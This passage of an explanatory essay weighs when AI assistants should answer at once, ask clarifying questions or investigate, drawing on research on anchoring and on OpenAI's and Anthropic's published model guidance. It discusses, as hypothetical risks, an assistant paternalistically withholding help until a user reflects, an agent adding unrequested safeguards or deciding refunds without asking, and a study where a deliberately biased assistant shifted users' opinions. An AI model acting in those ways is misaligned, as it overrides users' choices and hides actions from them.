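This calculation is only as reliable as the assistant's estimate of the chance that its best guess is right. Jo and colleagues admit that a prompt is very weak evidence of a user's state of mind. They call for long records of real conversations in which people have noted their goals and uncertainties, somewhat like the notes Jin's participants wrote.

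The list of actions also leaves out checking the course website, where the assistant would find this year's set question. The first three actions all involve talking to the user. A policy that included Liu's option of investigating would serve the applicant better than either proposal alone.

Jo and colleagues also explain why they don't expect other fixes to be enough. An assistant with a good memory could learn that someone programs in Python or likes bullet points, but a person's goals differ from one task to the next, so last month's cover letter may be little help with this month's statement. Specialised tools for tutoring or therapy can have the right stages built in, but most people take even those needs to a general assistant.

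Jo and colleagues argue that people often ask for help before they have formed a goal, and that people should do some of the thinking themselves even when the goal is clear. The child whose program printed 9 had a clear goal, but Jo and colleagues thought the child should also learn from the mistake. We can't judge whether they are right about that from evidence about unformed goals.

Jo and colleagues suggest measuring premature execution by *revision burden*, such as how often people edit their prompts or start again, and anchoring by *path dependence*, meaning how closely the final text resembles the assistant's first suggestion. Both measures are ambiguous. Someone may revise a lot because each draft helps her work out what she wants, and may keep most of a first draft because it was good. Jo and colleagues also recognise the deeper difficulty that nobody can observe how the same conversation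 would have gone if the assistant had answered differently. They would use simulated users for controlled comparisons and real people for the final evaluation.

### Whether people stay close to a first draft

Anchoring is the easiest of the three failures to test. Jo and colleagues report no experiment on it, but several other groups have run relevant controlled studies.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed 60 people an example design and asked them to sketch their own ideas. Participants who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those who worked without help, and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Because the researchers supplied the example, the study shows that a generator can strengthen people's attachment to an idea already in front of them. It did not separately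 measure attachment to the generator's own first picture.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. The bias was deliberate, and an opinion about social media isn't a goal for a piece of writing. Still, if suggestions can shift what people say they believe, they can probably shift what an undecided applicant says she wants her statement to be about.

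In a third experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers of very short stories access to ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas better on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. These stories also resembled one another more than the stories written without AI ideas did. The AI's ideas clearly influenced the writers, but many writers may have welcomed that influence.

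These studies are good evidence that AI suggestions narrow what people produce. They are much weaker evidence that people end up with something they would have rejected if they had seen the alternatives, which is what makes anchoring a failure. Researchers could test this by randomly giving each applicant one of two very different first drafts, letting her revise it for as long as she likes, and later showing her finished statements of both kinds. If applicants' statements still followed the drafts they were given, but both groups preferred the same kind, then the drafts had anchored some of them to the kind they liked less. If each group preferred its own kind, the drafts may have formed the preference, and it would be much harder to say that anyone had lost out.

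### Answering at once

Few researchers argue that an assistant should always answer immediately, but companies have commercial reasons to shorten the user's wait, whether it comes from thinking time or clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January the company shortened the default time its GPT-5.2 model spent thinking, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. In March it promoted GPT-5.4 as giving people what they asked for "with less back and forth".

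An assistant can often save users time by answering without asking questions first, because people can often reject a bad answer faster than they can answer two questions. Users also keep practical control, since they can always say "no, like this".

Jo and colleagues would reply that a preference for fast answers is an example of false satisfaction, in which people choose the quick answer in the moment and the drawbacks come later. That is possible, but people who were right to want a quick answer would show the same preference. OpenAI would have to follow users for longer to tell the two cases apart.

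GPT-5.4 also offers a compromise in ChatGPT, where it can show a plan of its thinking at the start and the user can redirect it while it works. She can react to the plan without having to answer a question first. This doesn't help a user who doesn't read the plan, and Zheng's experiment suggests that people may check less carefully once they feel the assistant has understood them.

### Facts and choices

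Liu's and Jo's proposals conflict over who should fill the gap. Liu wants an agent to find out what is missing and deal with it before the user notices. Jo fears that an assistant will settle things before the user has had a chance to think. Liu's approach helps when the facts settle what is missing, but if the choice was the user's to make, filling the gap is an intrusion, as Jo fears.

The checkout owner wouldn't choose to charge customers twice, so an agent that prevents it takes no decision away from the owner. But suppose the records show that forty customers have already paid twice. The shop could refund them automatically, write to them first, or offer store credit to those who complain. The agent can't tell from the records which option to choose, and if it picks one without asking, it makes a business decision for the owner.

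The applicant's request divides in the same way. The university's set question is a fact, so the assistant should look it up and use it. She should decide whether she applies to do research or to run services, even if the assistant could guess well from her emails. She should also decide whether to mention her mother's illness, even if the assistant finds it in her emails and including it could make the statement more moving.

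Some cases are less clear-cut. If the assistant discovers that the course funds only students who plan to do research, the decision is still hers, but she would want to know this before she makes it. The assistant should tell her rather than simply write the research version. New facts can also change a goal that seemed settled. If the owner learned that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, they might ask for a better confirmation page instead of retries.

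Users can also leave choices to the assistant. Someone who writes "you pick the theme" has made a decision, and an assistant that responds with six questions about themes ignores it. But it can be hard to tell whether a user has delegated a choice or just not mentioned it. The assistant can treat silence as permission to settle small matters and mention what it assumed, but not to choose the subject of a personal statement.

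### The charge of paternalism

Critics can fairly ask what entitles an assistant to decide that a person needs to reflect. The applicant asked for a draft. She may have three other applications due this week, or she may think best with a bad draft in front of her. If the assistant withholds the draft and asks what she wants the committee to remember, it replaces her idea of help with its own.

One of Jo and colleagues' own cases shows the danger. A professional children's author from France, whose English is weak, asks for help improving a paragraph. Jo and colleagues think the assistant should ideally ask what she means by "improve", propose two or three principles of revision, apply them with before-and-after examples, and explain them in terms she could reuse. Some authors would love this, but her publisher wants a proposal in English, and nothing in the case suggests that she wants to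 learn to write one without help.

Jo and colleagues say they want just enough friction for people to reflect on what help they need, without blocking progress. They accept that someone may reasonably want code that works without understanding it, but warn that this can backfire when bugs appear. This partly answers the objection. The assistant could go further by giving the applicant a rough draft straight away and offering to interview her instead. She would learn that another kind of help exists without having to do anything first to get the draft. The draft might still anchor her, so this only makes sense if the risk of anchoring is smaller than the annoyance of waiting, and nobody has measured that.

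Agents that investigate can also be paternalistic. An agent might add safeguards the owner never asked for because it has concluded that the business needs them. This may be harder to refuse than irritating questions, since the owner may not find out what the agent did.

Sometimes the developer decides, rather than the user or the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes an assistant that a developer has set up as an algebra tutor to give hints instead of answers. A student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The assistant should keep giving hints, because developers' instructions take priority over users'. In an ordinary chat without such instructions, the student could expect a solution. A school that chooses a tutor knows its pupils are there to learn, while a general assistant would have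 to guess. This is a good argument for letting institutions decide when to slow people down, at least where users know what kind of tool they are using.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An assistant has more reason to ask when it can act on its guess. Suppose the agent planning the birthday dinner is 90% sure about the restaurant, but booking requires a deposit that the daughter would lose if the agent guessed wrong. If the deposit is worth 0.5 on the earlier scale, a wrong guess loses 1.3 instead of 0.8. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13, more than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the agent should ask. It would have to be more than 92% sure to book without asking, compared with 87.5% for a plan she could reject.

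Asking before every step would be nearly as bad as never asking. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that people who constantly have to approve trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. It wants the agent and user to agree beforehand on a *scope of autonomy*: what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and check. The agent has to stay within this scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and must ask if it needs the scope widened.

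In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with meetings near Canary Wharf, and says to book everything. The assistant replies with a short list of what it is about to do. It assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights and proposes a $4,000 limit that the user never mentioned. The user then confirms the flights, hotel and transfers all at once. The list works well for unstated goals because the user can quickly spot a wrong assumption, but it would not reveal that the meetings had moved to another part of the city.

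Users catch less when they confirm just before payment. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet in November. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. She can catch a wrong price, but the agent has already chosen the hotel by then, and she may no longer be thinking about whether she wanted a different one.

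### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Neither company picks one of these answers for every request. The Model Spec says that when a request is unclear, an assistant should give an answer that works for several readings or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". For ordinary conversation, OpenAI's position is therefore close to answering at once. If the assistant is acting as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean towards caution and try to avoid irreversible harm. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", it should lean towards checking before doing anything with serious consequences.

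OpenAI also wants the assistant to consider goals and preferences that users, developers and third parties have not stated. But the assistant must never pursue a goal on its own unless the instructions state or logically imply it. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. The checkout case fits neither rule clearly. "Add a retry module" does not logically imply "charge each customer once", but any shop owner would want that, as would the customers. An agent could justify preventing double charges as part of interpreting the request, but issuing refunds would be much harder to justify.

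In the December 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level of authority, where context alone can override them, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". The instruction to ask clarifying questions was at that level in the February 2025 edition, according to a list in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. An assistant could therefore skip the questions when a user was obviously in a hurry, even if the user hadn't asked it to.

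OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. Its summary of the changes includes clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which could matter to people in the checkout owner's position. The summary does not mention the rule on unclear requests.

Anthropic relies more on judgment and less on formal scopes. In its constitution, published in January 2026, it asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what the user wants, taking the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should meet the user's unspoken standards without assuming too much about what she "really" wants. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The user keeps the right to make decisions within her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then fix it her way.

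Anthropic's test for whether people should do their own thinking is whether they would endorse relying on Claude if they reflected on it. If someone who asks for code doesn't want to learn programming, Claude should just write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help. Under this test, Claude should give the French author her paragraph and, if she asks, her principles of revision. The test is less useful for the applicant, who hasn't said whether she wants to improve her skills and may not have thought about it.

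Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It considers a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. OpenAI takes much the same position, relying on agreed limits and backups. Both companies are therefore most definite about actions that can't be undone, and leave far more to the model's judgment when the only risk is producing a draft that the user might have wanted to think about first.
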